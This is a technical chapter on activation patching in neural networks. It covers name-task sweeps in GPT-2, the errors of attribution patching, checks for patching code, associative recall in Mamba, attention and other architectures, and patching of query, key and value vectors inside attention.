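Nanda's example on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small is a sweep in its simplest form. The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". In the early layers, restoring the block input at the changed name brings back the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the position where restoring works shifts to the last token of the prompt.

The experiment's design determines where this path starts and ends, but Nanda learned from the sweep that the shift is fairly sharp and that no token in between carries the information. The shift also occurs where expected, since the S-inhibition heads, which pass information about the repeated name to the last position, are in layers 7 and 8.

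However, the grid doesn't show what the network computes from the name. Nanda points out that the heads in layers 7 and 8 could have moved the name itself, with the network detecting only at the last position that it is a repeat. Recovery would shift from one token to the other in the same way.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran a larger sweep on the same model and task, with 12 layers, 15 positions and 30 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in their names. Restoring the name of the indirect object gave positive scores at every layer. Restoring the repeated name gave strongly negative scores in early layers, which faded by the middle of the network. The last position became important at layers 10 and 11.

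These layer numbers refer to block inputs, so blocks 9 and 10 brought the answer to the last position. Munigety got consistent results by restoring single heads at that position. In layer 9, head 9 recovered 1.02 of the gap and head 6 recovered 0.32. In layer 10, head 0 recovered 0.11, while head 7 scored −0.54 on the same measure.

Munigety reads the negative scores at the repeated name as evidence of S-inhibition, but in the earliest layers they have a simpler explanation. Suppose the clean prompt is about Mary and John, with John repeated, and the corrupted prompt is about Alice and Bob, with Bob repeated. Restoring the first "John" at layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt into "When Alice and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". No name repeats now, and John is a sensible answer. The score is Mary's logit minus John's, so it falls. We would expect a negative score here from any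 network that can do the task, whether or not it has heads that suppress repeated names.

The fading of the negative scores is better evidence for S-inhibition. By the middle layers, the network has probably encoded that the name at this position is repeated, because it is repeated in the corrupted prompt. The network can then ignore the position even after the vector for "John" has replaced the one for "Bob".

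### A 36-layer sweep on edited images

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 36-layer model that answers questions about images. They used 197 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one edited to change the right answer. For example, a two-legged ostrich is given a third leg, and the question is how many legs it has. The model answered 138 of the normal images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones, mostly because it kept giving the familiar number.

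Zhou and colleagues tested only the last token of the prompt. One layer at a time, they copied that token's vector from the edited-image run into the normal-image run and measured the change in the logit difference between the edited count ("3") and the familiar one ("2").

| Where the copied vector enters | Mean change in logit difference | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Input of block 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
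| Input of block 28 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the last block | 0.301 | 100% |

Copying the last position after the final block reproduces the edited-image output by construction, so the last row's value of 0.301 logits is the average difference between the two runs. That difference is very small, which is consistent with the model seldom changing its answer. The sweep traces a slight shift in preference, not a change of answer from "2" to "3".

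About half of that shift reaches the last position in block 27. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the late states influence the answer and the earlier ones do not. This is right for the last position, but the sweep left out the other positions, and most of the effect at the input of block 27 depends on them. Copying every position there would have to produce the full 0.301, while copying the last position alone produces only 0.067. The information may have been in use at other positions all along, for example at the image tokens, and only moved to the last position late.

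They also copied vectors at several layers in a row. Copying at layers 25 to 31 together gave 0.247, and copying at layers 32 to 35 gave 0.301. These figures add nothing to the single-layer results. Each copy replaces the one before it, and no later token can read from the last position, so only the copy at the highest layer in the range affects the result.

### Before and after the MLP

Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap at the point between block 27's attention and its MLP to find out which part of the block was responsible. The change was 0.067 when they swapped at the block's input, 0.227 after attention and 0.223 at the block's output. They attributed an increase of 0.160 to attention and a change of −0.003 to the MLP.

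The result for the MLP is no evidence that it was idle, because it has to be zero. Suppose we restore the vector $u_p^{\ell}$, which the MLP is about to read. The block then computes

$$x_p^{\ell+1} = u_p^{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{norm}(u_p^{\text{clean}})\big) = x_p^{\ell+1,\,\text{clean}}$$

This is the vector we would have copied in by restoring the position after the MLP. The other positions are also the same in both cases, because the block's mixer has already finished and the MLP does not move information between positions. The rest of the run, including the output, is therefore identical.

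The argument holds for any block in which the MLP follows the mixer, whatever the MLP computes. For the MLPs of layers 26 to 28, Zhou and colleagues measured gains between −0.006 and 0.001, which are presumably rounding errors. The jump in block 27 was therefore bound to appear at the attention step, but the experiment did show that the jump happens in block 27 and not in another block.

Testing the MLP requires separating its output from the rest of the stream. One way is to restore only the MLP's output and leave $u_p^{\ell}$ corrupted. If the answer returns, that output carries enough of the feature by itself. Another way is to restore $u_p^{\ell}$ but hold the MLP's output at its corrupted value. If the answer no longer returns, later blocks depend on what the MLP computes from the restored vector.

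In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used the second approach. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, for example 60 and 10 in the clean prompt and 3 and 10 in the corrupted one. The information about the first number is at that number's position up to the input of block 14, where one attention head copies it to the position of the second number.

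When a swap succeeded, the model answered 3, not 60. The copied state made the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then output the number actually in the prompt.

Hindupur and colleagues next swapped the part of the vector that holds both numbers, just before the MLP of block 14, while keeping chosen MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Holding just 12 neurons fixed, six in block 14 and six in block 15, greatly weakened the swap's effect, so the MLPs do much of the comparing of the two numbers. However, restoring the vector before and after block 14's MLP and subtracting the results would have given that MLP a gain of zero.

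### Cost and the gradient shortcut

A sweep needs one restored run for each combination of layer, position and pair. With 32 layers, 20 positions and 100 pairs, that makes 64,000 restored runs, plus 200 ordinary runs for the clean and corrupted scores.

A program can save time by storing the corrupted run and restarting at block $\ell$, since nothing changes below the restored layer. This cuts the work nearly in half. It can also skip the positions before the changed token, and test every fourth boundary first, then fill in the gaps where the scores change. These shortcuts are unnecessary for small models. Munigety's sweep took 5,400 restored runs, and all the experiments in that paper took about twenty minutes without a graphics processor.

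Finer sweeps are much more expensive. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so restoring each one at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 runs for a single pair. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster approximation. It uses the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of a very small change in each internal state, and assumes that the effect of the full swap is proportional:

$$m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \big(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corr}}\big) \cdot \nabla_x m$$

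Here $\nabla_x m$ is the gradient in the corrupted run. One backward pass computes all the gradients, so a clean run, a corrupted run and that backward pass are enough to estimate every restoration. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation for the heads of GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for whole residual vectors. One reason is normalisation. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. The network scales it to length 1, then computes the score as the second coordinate minus the first. If the corrupted vector is (1, 0) and the clean vector is (0, 1), restoring the clean vector raises the score from −1 to 1, a gain of 2.

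At (1, 0), a small change in the first coordinate has no effect, because normalisation undoes any change in length. A small increase in the second coordinate raises the score at a rate of 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 1). The difference between the vectors is (−1, 1), so the estimated gain is 1, half the true value. The estimate includes the effect of adding the clean feature but misses the effect of removing the corrupted one. Nanda had expected estimates for residual vectors near the last layer to be almost perfect, but found that normalisation ruined them.

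Normalisation causes much smaller errors when the swap changes only a small part of the stream, such as the output of a single head. Swapping whole vectors also makes other errors more likely. If an attention weight is close to 0, small changes barely affect it, so the gradient predicts no effect even where the full swap would raise the weight to 1. A whole vector also carries many features, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

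Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error mathematically. Write $\delta$ for the change in the state and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The largest part of the error is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

which grows with the square of the change. It depends on how the whole network after the swap responds, and looking only at the component that was swapped doesn't predict it. This term can be computed with one more backward pass and added to the estimate.

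The correction works well when the swap is small enough. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important heads for each task, relative to the range of true effects. For GPT-2 on the names task, the one-step correction cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the swap into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, where the swaps change the states more, the one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. Their main results are for heads and neurons, but the problem should be worse for whole block inputs, where $\delta$ is usually larger.

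Running a few exact restorations can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the estimation errors for many components on one prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

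An exact sweep usually makes sense for block inputs, because there are far fewer of them than heads or neurons and the gradient approximation is least accurate for them. Attribution patching is more useful afterwards, for choosing which heads or neurons inside a block to test exactly.

### Checking the code

Papers number layers differently. Nanda and Munigety label a restoration by the block that reads the vector next. Zhou and colleagues label it by the block that has just written the vector, so their layer 27 is the input of block 28. Reading their plot as showing block inputs would wrongly credit the jump to block 26. Hindupur and colleagues also call the vectors that block 14 reads the layer 13 stream. It helps to convert both sweeps to block inputs before comparing them.

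Software conventions can also cause errors. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states has one more entry than the model has blocks. Entry 0 is the embedding, so entry $\ell$ is the input of block $\ell$. In many models, the last entry has already gone through the final normalisation, so copying it back to a point before that step normalises it twice. Some tools also add a start token to the prompt, which shifts every position by one.

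A self-patch check catches some of these errors. The program overwrites a state with the saved state from the same run, which should change nothing. Zhou and colleagues did this at every layer and got a change of exactly zero. If a program saves the state at one place and writes it at another, the output will normally change. The check still passes, though, if the program saves and writes at the same wrong place.

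The results that follow from construction can catch these remaining errors:

- Restoring the only changed token at layer 0 must give a recovery score of 1. If the code actually writes to the input of block 1, the score will usually be lower.
- Restoring a position before the changed token must give 0 at every layer. A nonzero score often means that the positions are misaligned.
- Restoring all positions at any one layer must give 1. If it doesn't, the code is probably missing a position or altering the vectors as it copies them.

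## Associative recall in seven architectures

The three mechanisms in the hand-worked recall network differed only at boundary 1, the input of layer 1. Arora and colleagues ran the restoration at that boundary on trained networks of seven architectures to learn why some architectures solve associative recall and others fail, and whether networks with similar accuracy solve it in the same way.

### The networks and the task

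Each network had two layers and learned the task from scratch. A prompt listed 32 key–value pairs, then a divider token, then one of the keys as the query. Keys and values came from separate sets totaling 8,192 tokens. Training used 100,032 prompts and evaluation used 320. The training loss covered only the answer to the query.

The networks differed in their sequence mixers. The transformer used attention in both layers, and BaseConv used convolutions in both. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, had the convolution in layer 0 and the linear attention in layer 1. Linear attention needs less compute than standard attention and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Hyena used long convolutions, which can span the whole prompt. H3, DeltaNet and Mamba passed a recurrent state of fixed size along the sequence. Arora and colleagues group all six alternatives to attention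 as state space models (SSMs).

They trained each architecture at five widths, from 16 to 256 numbers per residual-stream vector, and kept the best learning rate for each combination of architecture and width. Each experiment involved training about 200 networks, so they tried roughly six learning rates per combination, widely spaced over a thousandfold range.

They corrupted prompts by changing the key token. They then restored the layer 1 block input at the key, value or query token and measured the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average probabilities at width 256, in percent.

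| Architecture | Clean | Corrupted | Key token restored | Value token restored | Query token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

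Picking one of the 32 listed values at random gives the right answer 3.1% of the time, so the better networks perform close to chance in their corrupted runs.

### Reading the patterns

Attention and Based recover completely at the value token and not at all elsewhere. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover completely at the query token instead. Arora and colleagues take the first pattern as evidence of induction and the second as evidence of direct retrieval in layer 0.

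Recovery in these five networks is all or nothing, unlike the gradual rises common in language models. Hyena mostly fails at the task, giving the right answer a probability of only 30%, but that whole 30% depends on the query token, as Mamba's 90% does. So we can infer little about how well a network performs from where recovery occurs.

The last two rows don't support any conclusion about mechanism, because the gaps between clean and corrupted scores are too small. BaseConv's gap of 0.7 percentage points would give recovery scores of 0.43 at the key token, 0.71 at the value token and 0.57 at the query token, and H3 would get a perfect score at the query token. At width 128, H3's tiny gap closes at the key token instead. Arora and colleagues classify both architectures as having failed to learn the task.

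One working Mamba network, at width 32, recovers mostly at the key token, while the Mamba networks at the other four widths recover at the query token. At width 32, the clean score is 74.4% and the corrupted score is 3.2%. Restoring the query token gives only 3.4%, while restoring the key token gives 70.9%, so layer 1 does the retrieval in this network. Restoring every position at this boundary would have to give 74.4%, so the missing 3.5 points depend on clean vectors at other positions. The layer Mamba uses for recall therefore depends on the particular trained network.

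Networks of different depths show a similar pattern. For this comparison, Arora and colleagues restored the mixer's output at the query token in each layer to find which layer writes the answer there. Among networks with one to three layers, Mamba and Hyena mostly used layer 0, however many layers followed. Some Mamba networks used the last layer, but none of the three-layer ones used the middle layer. Attention and Based mostly used layer 1, as expected for the second step of induction, though layer 2 also contributed in some three-layer networks.

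Changing only the key token can't rule out the pointer mechanism, because that mechanism would also give recovery at the query token. However, it needs a second block to follow the pointer, and Mamba can do the task without one. At width 256, Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer and 91.25% with two. Hyena also did slightly better with one layer, at 31.56% against 29.69%. A two-layer network might still use a different method, but these results show that one Mamba block is enough for the whole task.

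Attention and Based both fail with one layer. Based fails because its only layer is a convolution, which cannot search the list. One-layer attention can search, but the vector at each value token contains nothing about the key before it. The two-layer transformer also depends on knowing the order of the tokens. Arora and colleagues had mistakenly added position information to every architecture, so they compared results with and without it. Without position information, attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%, while the SSMs generally did better. Attention's drop fits induction, whose first step has to find the token immediately before each value.

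### Two stages inside one Mamba block

"Direct retrieval" describes where the answer reappears at a block boundary, not what happens inside the block. A Mamba block has two components that move information between positions. First, a short convolution combines each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, using fixed weights. A recurrence then uses the result to update the state. In the revised version of January 2026, Arora and colleagues looked at the step between these two components.

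A simplified, fully linear Mamba makes it clear why the order matters. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, used such a network to work out how recall happens. Write $c_t$ for the convolution's output at position $t$. From $c_t$ alone, the block computes some content $v_t$ to store, an address $a_t$ to store it under, and a lookup vector $r_t$. The state $h_t$ and the output at the query position $q$ are

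$$h_t = h_{t-1} + v_t a_t^{\top}, \qquad h_q r_q = \sum_{t \le q} v_t \,(a_t \cdot r_q)$$

Each position adds one item to the state. The lookup at the final position then retrieves each item in proportion to how well its address matches the query. For the query C to retrieve the value 3, some position must store content that includes 3 under an address that includes C. The address and content vectors both come from the same $c_t$, so the convolution must already have combined C and 3 at that position.

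This can happen in several places in the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". The table shows which tokens the convolution combines at the value 3, the next key F and the next value 9. The kernel size is the number of tokens the convolution covers, 4 in a standard Mamba.

| Kernel size | Over the value 3 | Over the next key F | Over the next value 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | F | 9 |
| 2 | C 3 | 3 F | F 9 |
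| 3 | 2 C 3 | C 3 F | 3 F 9 |
| 4 | A 2 C 3 | 2 C 3 F | C 3 F 9 |

A standard Mamba could therefore bind C to 3 at any of three positions. Arora and colleagues restored the convolution's output at the value token and, separately, at the next key token, averaging over 64 prompts. Their fast version of Mamba did not allow swaps inside the block, so they loaded the trained weights into a plain PyTorch version and checked that the networks performed as before.

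They ran this test on all their Mamba networks, across widths and learning rates. Ten had learned the task to a meaningful degree. In nine of them, key information moved to the next key token in layer 0, so restoring the convolution's output over F brought back the answer 3. In the tenth, which had width 32, key information moved to the value token in layer 1. This may well be the network that delayed retrieval to layer 1 in the block-input test.

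In the nine networks, the convolution first gathers C and 3 at the F. The recurrence stores the pair, and the final C retrieves it. Arora and colleagues call it unusual to use the next key token for this, but they count the process as induction because it associates key and value at an intermediate token before retrieval. Under that definition, the same network performs direct retrieval when we look only at block inputs and induction when we look inside the block.

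Restoring block inputs could not have revealed this, even at every position. At boundary 0, the vector over F is the same in both runs. By boundary 1, layer 0 has already searched its state and written the result at the query token, so a clean vector over F comes too late. The missing step shows up only at a site between the convolution and the recurrence. In the earlier table of mechanisms, it needs both a new row and a new column:

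| Site | Induction over two blocks | Direct retrieval, no intermediate token | Two stages inside block 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary 0 | key token | key token | key token |
| Convolution output in block 0 | value token (in Based) | key token | next key token |
| Boundary 1 | value token | query token | query token |
| Boundary 2 | query token | query token | query token |

The last two columns agree at every boundary, so a full sweep over block inputs gives identical results for them.

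Like Mamba, Based uses a short convolution to associate key and value, then a longer-range component to retrieve the value. In Based these are separate layers with a block boundary between them, and restoring the value token at that boundary works. Mamba has both in one block. Much of the apparent difference between the two architectures therefore comes from where the block boundaries fall. A real difference remains, because Based gathers the key and value at the value token, while most of the Mamba networks gather them at the next key token.

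We don't know whether DeltaNet and Hyena also have an intermediate step, because Arora and colleagues ran this internal test only on Mamba. Hyena could have one, since it has a short convolution like Mamba. For DeltaNet and Hyena, "direct retrieval" therefore still describes only what happens at block boundaries.

### Does Mamba need its convolution?

If the convolution makes the association, a kernel too short to cover both key and value should prevent recall. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba with kernel sizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and with no convolution. Performance was near zero with no convolution and with size 1, then jumped at size 2. This matches the table of kernel sizes, where size 2 is the smallest that covers both C and 3. The Based architecture failed in the same way when its kernel was too short, and also when a long convolution replaced the short one.

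The working networks with kernel size 2 can't use the next key token in the same way, because a two-token window over F no longer reaches back to C. The association must form over the value token or by some route through the recurrence. Restoring the value token at the layer 1 block input still had no effect in any of these networks, as we would expect if layer 0 had already finished the retrieval.

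Koren and colleagues found the association at the value token in their one-layer linear networks, which used a kernel of size 2. They multiplied the trained weight matrices together to see how each token affects what the network stores and looks up. The storage address depended almost entirely on the previous token, and the stored content on the current one. For example, when "3" follows "C", the network stores "3" under "C". Two independent analyses therefore agree that Mamba associates first and retrieves second within a single block. They differ on the position of the association, which the kernel size could explain.

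Koren and colleagues also found that recall failed completely when they removed the convolution. The fully linear version has to fail, because without a convolution each term in the sum depends only on the query and a single earlier token, so reordering the earlier tokens doesn't change the total. The network would give the same answer for "A 2 C 3" as for "A 3 C 2", however it was trained.

The full Mamba doesn't have this limitation. Each new token also controls how much of the old state fades, so the order of the tokens affects the result even without a convolution. Whether that is enough for recall depends on training, and the evidence conflicts.

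Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained one-layer networks on prompts with several queries each. With a carefully tuned learning rate, Mamba reached 99% accuracy, and 98% without its convolution. They found that recurrent networks learn recall only within a narrow range of learning rates and score near zero outside it, while two-layer attention succeeds over a wide range. Arora and colleagues tried about six rates per setting and could easily have missed a range that narrow. Okpekpe and Orvieto also trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 16.

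In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) compared small one-layer networks with recurrent states of the same size, adding or removing one component at a time. The table shows accuracy on 32 pairs, first with a shared learning rate, then with the best rate for each network that has no convolution.

| Recurrence | With convolution | Without, same learning rate | Without, best learning rate |
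|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.983 | 0.518 | 0.870 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.592 | 0.151 | 0.172 |

Tuning the learning rate recovered most of the performance that Gated DeltaNet, a variant of DeltaNet that also gradually decays its old state, lost without its convolution. Tuning hardly helped Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. However, Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which learned less well than the official one, scoring 0.592 with the convolution against 0.867. A better-trained Mamba-2 might therefore also have scored higher without the convolution.

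The starting weights also matter. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) chose weights that made it easier for Mamba's layers to imitate attention, and recall became substantially easier to learn.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba needs short convolutions to perform associative recall. Given the 98% result, this is too strong as a claim about what Mamba can learn. Their experiments show that Mamba failed without a convolution under their training setup, and that most of their successful networks used the convolution to form the association. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared accuracies and training curves but made no internal swaps, so it is not yet known how a Mamba network without a convolution binds a key to its value in this task.

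Adding a convolution to attention gives clearer evidence of what the convolution does. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one-layer attention scored 2% on its own and 99% with a convolution applied before it computes its key vectors. The convolution lets attention match the vector over 3 on C, which would otherwise take a whole extra layer. A convolution before the query vectors alone left the score at 2%.

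It is less clear why Mamba did worse than attention in the main comparison. It may be because Mamba has to fit the whole list into a state of fixed size, while attention keeps a separate vector for every position. Koren and colleagues proved that reliable recall requires $ND$ to grow at least in proportion to $N_f \log V$, where $D$ is the network's width, $N$ is the number of state entries per channel, $N_f$ is the number of pairs and $V$ is the vocabulary size. But a shortage of space would not explain why two-layer Mamba scored lower than one-layer Mamba at the same width, which looks more like a training problem.

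### Pairs that are not adjacent

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes right after the key, so a convolution with fixed weights can pair them by distance alone. Language rarely works like this. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where a reader has to use the structure of the sentence to connect "chicken" with "John".

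They designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to remove this shortcut. A random grammar generates each prompt by repeatedly replacing symbols with longer strings. The last token a rule produces is the parent of the other symbols from that rule. If a rule produces "b c a", then a is the parent of b and c, so the answer to the query b is a. Another rule might expand c into "f g c", making the string "b f g c a". The answer is still a, but it is now four tokens after b instead of two. Here b is the key token and a is the value token.

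The main patterns were the same as before. Restoring the value token at the layer 1 block input recovered most of the performance in attention and Based. It also recovered performance in BaseConv, which learned this task after failing at ordinary recall. In the other SSMs, restoring the query or key token recovered performance. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, which is surprising given its short convolution.

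When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, Mamba still learned the task, scoring 93.4% at width 256, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Interventions on block inputs now restored its performance mainly at the value token, and the same was true with a kernel of size 1. Without a useful convolution, Mamba learned induction over two layers, much as attention does. The same architecture can therefore produce different results in the block-input test depending on its components and its task.

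Unlike ordinary recall, this task lets a network partly guess the answer from memory, because it uses only 20 different tokens and the grammar makes some parents more likely than others. Corrupted prompts therefore scored well above zero. One-layer attention reached 74.69% accuracy at width 256, although it had failed at ordinary recall.

To check how much the networks had memorised, Arora and colleagues trained new ones with a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs held back. Attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 95.62% on pairs it had seen to 68.12% on the held-back ones, and every other architecture also did much worse. Memorisation clearly raised accuracy but doesn't fully explain it.

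Restoration worked at largely the same positions for familiar and new pairs, except in BaseConv, which relied much less on the value token for new pairs. Overall, networks that used induction did not generalise better than those that used direct retrieval. This gives little support to Arora and colleagues' earlier suggestion that checking for induction is a way to check for a robust solution.

### How far the results reach

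These experiments are unusually easy to interpret because the networks are small and the task has only one feature to trace. A language model has many more layers, and retrieval could be split across several of them or repeated in more than one. Its prompts also contain other clues to the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only synthetic tasks.

Their sample is limited even among small networks, since the main table shows only one selected network per architecture. Training can also be erratic. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at 128 and 84.8% at 256, which is hard to explain by width. Boesch and Wee trained one version of DeltaNet from 20 different random seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 9% to 93%. If chance affects accuracy this much, it may also affect which mechanism a network learns, as the Mamba network at width 32 suggests. The nine Mamba networks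 that used the next key token are better evidence than a single one, but they came from a sweep over widths and learning rates, not from repeated training at one setting.

There is some evidence that the convolution plays a similar part in a language model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that, in the task about John and Mary, convolutions in layer 39 move the names one position forward. The recurrence in the same layer then stores them. A sweep over block inputs could identify layer 39 as important, but finding the shift would require a swap inside the layer.

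## Telling query, key and value vectors apart inside attention

In the two-layer attention network that Arora and colleagues trained, restoring the layer 1 block input at the value token recovered all of the clean performance. Under induction, the key vector at that position matches the query. But the restoration replaced the whole residual-stream vector there, and attention computes both a key vector and a value vector from it, so the recovery alone doesn't show which of the two brought back the answer. Finding out requires swapping vectors inside the attention layer.

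### What attention computes from a block input

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own weight matrices. Write $\bar{x}_i$ for the normalised block input at position $i$. One head computes

$$q_i = W_Q\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\,\bar{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\bar{x}_j$$

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

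The match score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query vector at position $i$ fits the key vector at an earlier position $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Another matrix, $W_O$, maps $o_i$ back into the residual stream at position $i$, the reading position.

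The earlier position affects this output only through $k_j$ and $v_j$, and the head computes both from the same vector $\bar{x}_j$. Restoring the block input at $j$ therefore changes both, in every head of the layer. It also changes the query vector at $j$, which affects where position $j$ attends. Finally, it leaves a clean vector in the residual stream for all later layers. Any of these changes could bring back the answer.

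### Restoring one vector at a time

Finer patches change one of the three vectors during the corrupted run and leave the other two as they are:

- **Key-only.** Replace $k_j$ with its clean version and recompute the match scores and attention weights.
- **Value-only.** Replace $v_j$ and keep the corrupted run's attention weights.
- **Query-only.** Replace $q_i$ at the reading position and recompute the scores and weights.

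Restoring key and value vectors leaves the residual stream at the earlier position corrupted, because these vectors exist only inside the layer. If restoring both together, in all heads of one layer, recovers as much as restoring the block input, then what those heads read from the earlier position is enough to explain the recovery.

A small example shows what patching can distinguish. One head has vectors that are single numbers ($d = 1$). Its query is 3, and two earlier positions have keys 1 and 0 and values +1 and −1. The clean match scores are (3, 0), the attention weights are 0.9526 and 0.0474, and the output is 0.905.

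Suppose the corruption changes the first key from 1 to 0. The scores become (0, 0), each position gets half of the attention, and the output is 0. Restoring the keys returns the output to 0.905. Restoring the values changes nothing, because they were the same in both runs. The table lists other corruptions of the same head.

| What the corruption changes | Corrupted output | Keys restored | Values restored | Query restored |
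|---|---|---|---|---|
| First key, from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, from 3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.905 |
| The two values, exchanged | −0.905 | −0.905 | 0.905 | −0.905 |
| First key to 0 and values exchanged | 0 | −0.905 | 0 | 0 |
| First key and query, both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the patch that works identifies the vector that the corruption changed. The fourth row is harder to read. The head now needs both its clean keys and its clean values, but restoring the values alone has no effect, because equal weights on +1 and −1 cancel whichever position holds which. Restoring the keys alone moves the output in the wrong direction, since the head then attends to the position that holds −1. In general, the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs has three parts:

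$$\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j^{\text{corr}} \;+\; \sum_j a_j^{\text{corr}}\, \Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j$$

where $\Delta$ means clean minus corrupted. When only the keys have altered the weights, the first part is the effect of restoring the keys and the second is the effect of restoring the values. The third appears only when we restore both. In the fourth row the parts are −0.905, 0 and 1.810.

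A value-only patch with no effect doesn't prove that the value vector is irrelevant, because the corrupted run may give that position too little attention for its value to affect the output. A key-only patch that fully restores the answer is much better evidence of irrelevance, because the value vectors stayed corrupted throughout.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "payload" and "routing". An attention sink is a position, often the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of the text. The study tested the sink's payload by replacing its value vector with one from an unrelated example while keeping the attention weights. It tested routing by removing attention to the sink while leaving the values unchanged.

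### Shared keys and rotated positions

In many models, a key-only patch is hard to confine to one head because heads share keys. *PeekKV* (2026) describes grouped-query attention, which most open-weight models now use, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. Each head has its own query vectors, but the heads in a group share one set of key and value vectors. Overwriting a key vector therefore changes the match scores of every head in the group.

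The solution is to leave the shared vector in place and recompute one head's scores. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does this in a model that processes images and text, with four heads in each group. The paper recomputes the chosen head's scores for image tokens, using that head's own query and the other run's keys. The values, the head's scores for text tokens and the other three heads stay the same.

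A key vector affects every later position that attends to it, and those positions may pass altered information on to the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) avoids this by substituting vectors only when they are read by the positions that produce the answer. It swaps keys and values together, so it tests what the whole connection carries but doesn't distinguish their separate effects.

The second complication is position. Many models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to their position in the text, a method called rotary position encoding. The formulas in *GTA* (2025) apply the rotation to queries and keys but not to values. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score depends on

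$$(R_i q) \cdot (R_j k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k),$$

so only the distance between the two positions matters. When the clean and corrupted prompts line up token by token, a key vector moves between runs at the same position, and it makes no difference whether we copy it before or after rotation.

Whether we copy a key vector before or after rotation matters when the source and target positions differ. If we copy a rotated key from position 10 to position 14, its attention score with a query at position 20 reflects a distance of 10 instead of 6, and the match may fail for that reason alone. Copying the key before rotation avoids the problem. Some models, such as Qwen3, also normalise each head's queries and keys before rotating them, so it helps to report exactly where the patch happens. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) edits key vectors before both steps, while *How VLMs Plan What's Next* copies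 query vectors after both.

### Labels in the values, classes in the keys

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used these patches to find out how language models learn a classification from examples. Their prompts list sentences, each followed by an arrow and an invented label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The last line gives a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. This resembles associative recall, except that the model looks up a class of sentence instead of a token.

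The experiments used the base versions of three small language models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, measured in nats (natural-log units), so a score of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the other. The experiments used reverse patching, which copies vectors from a changed prompt into the intact run, so a large negative effect means the copied vectors carry the change.

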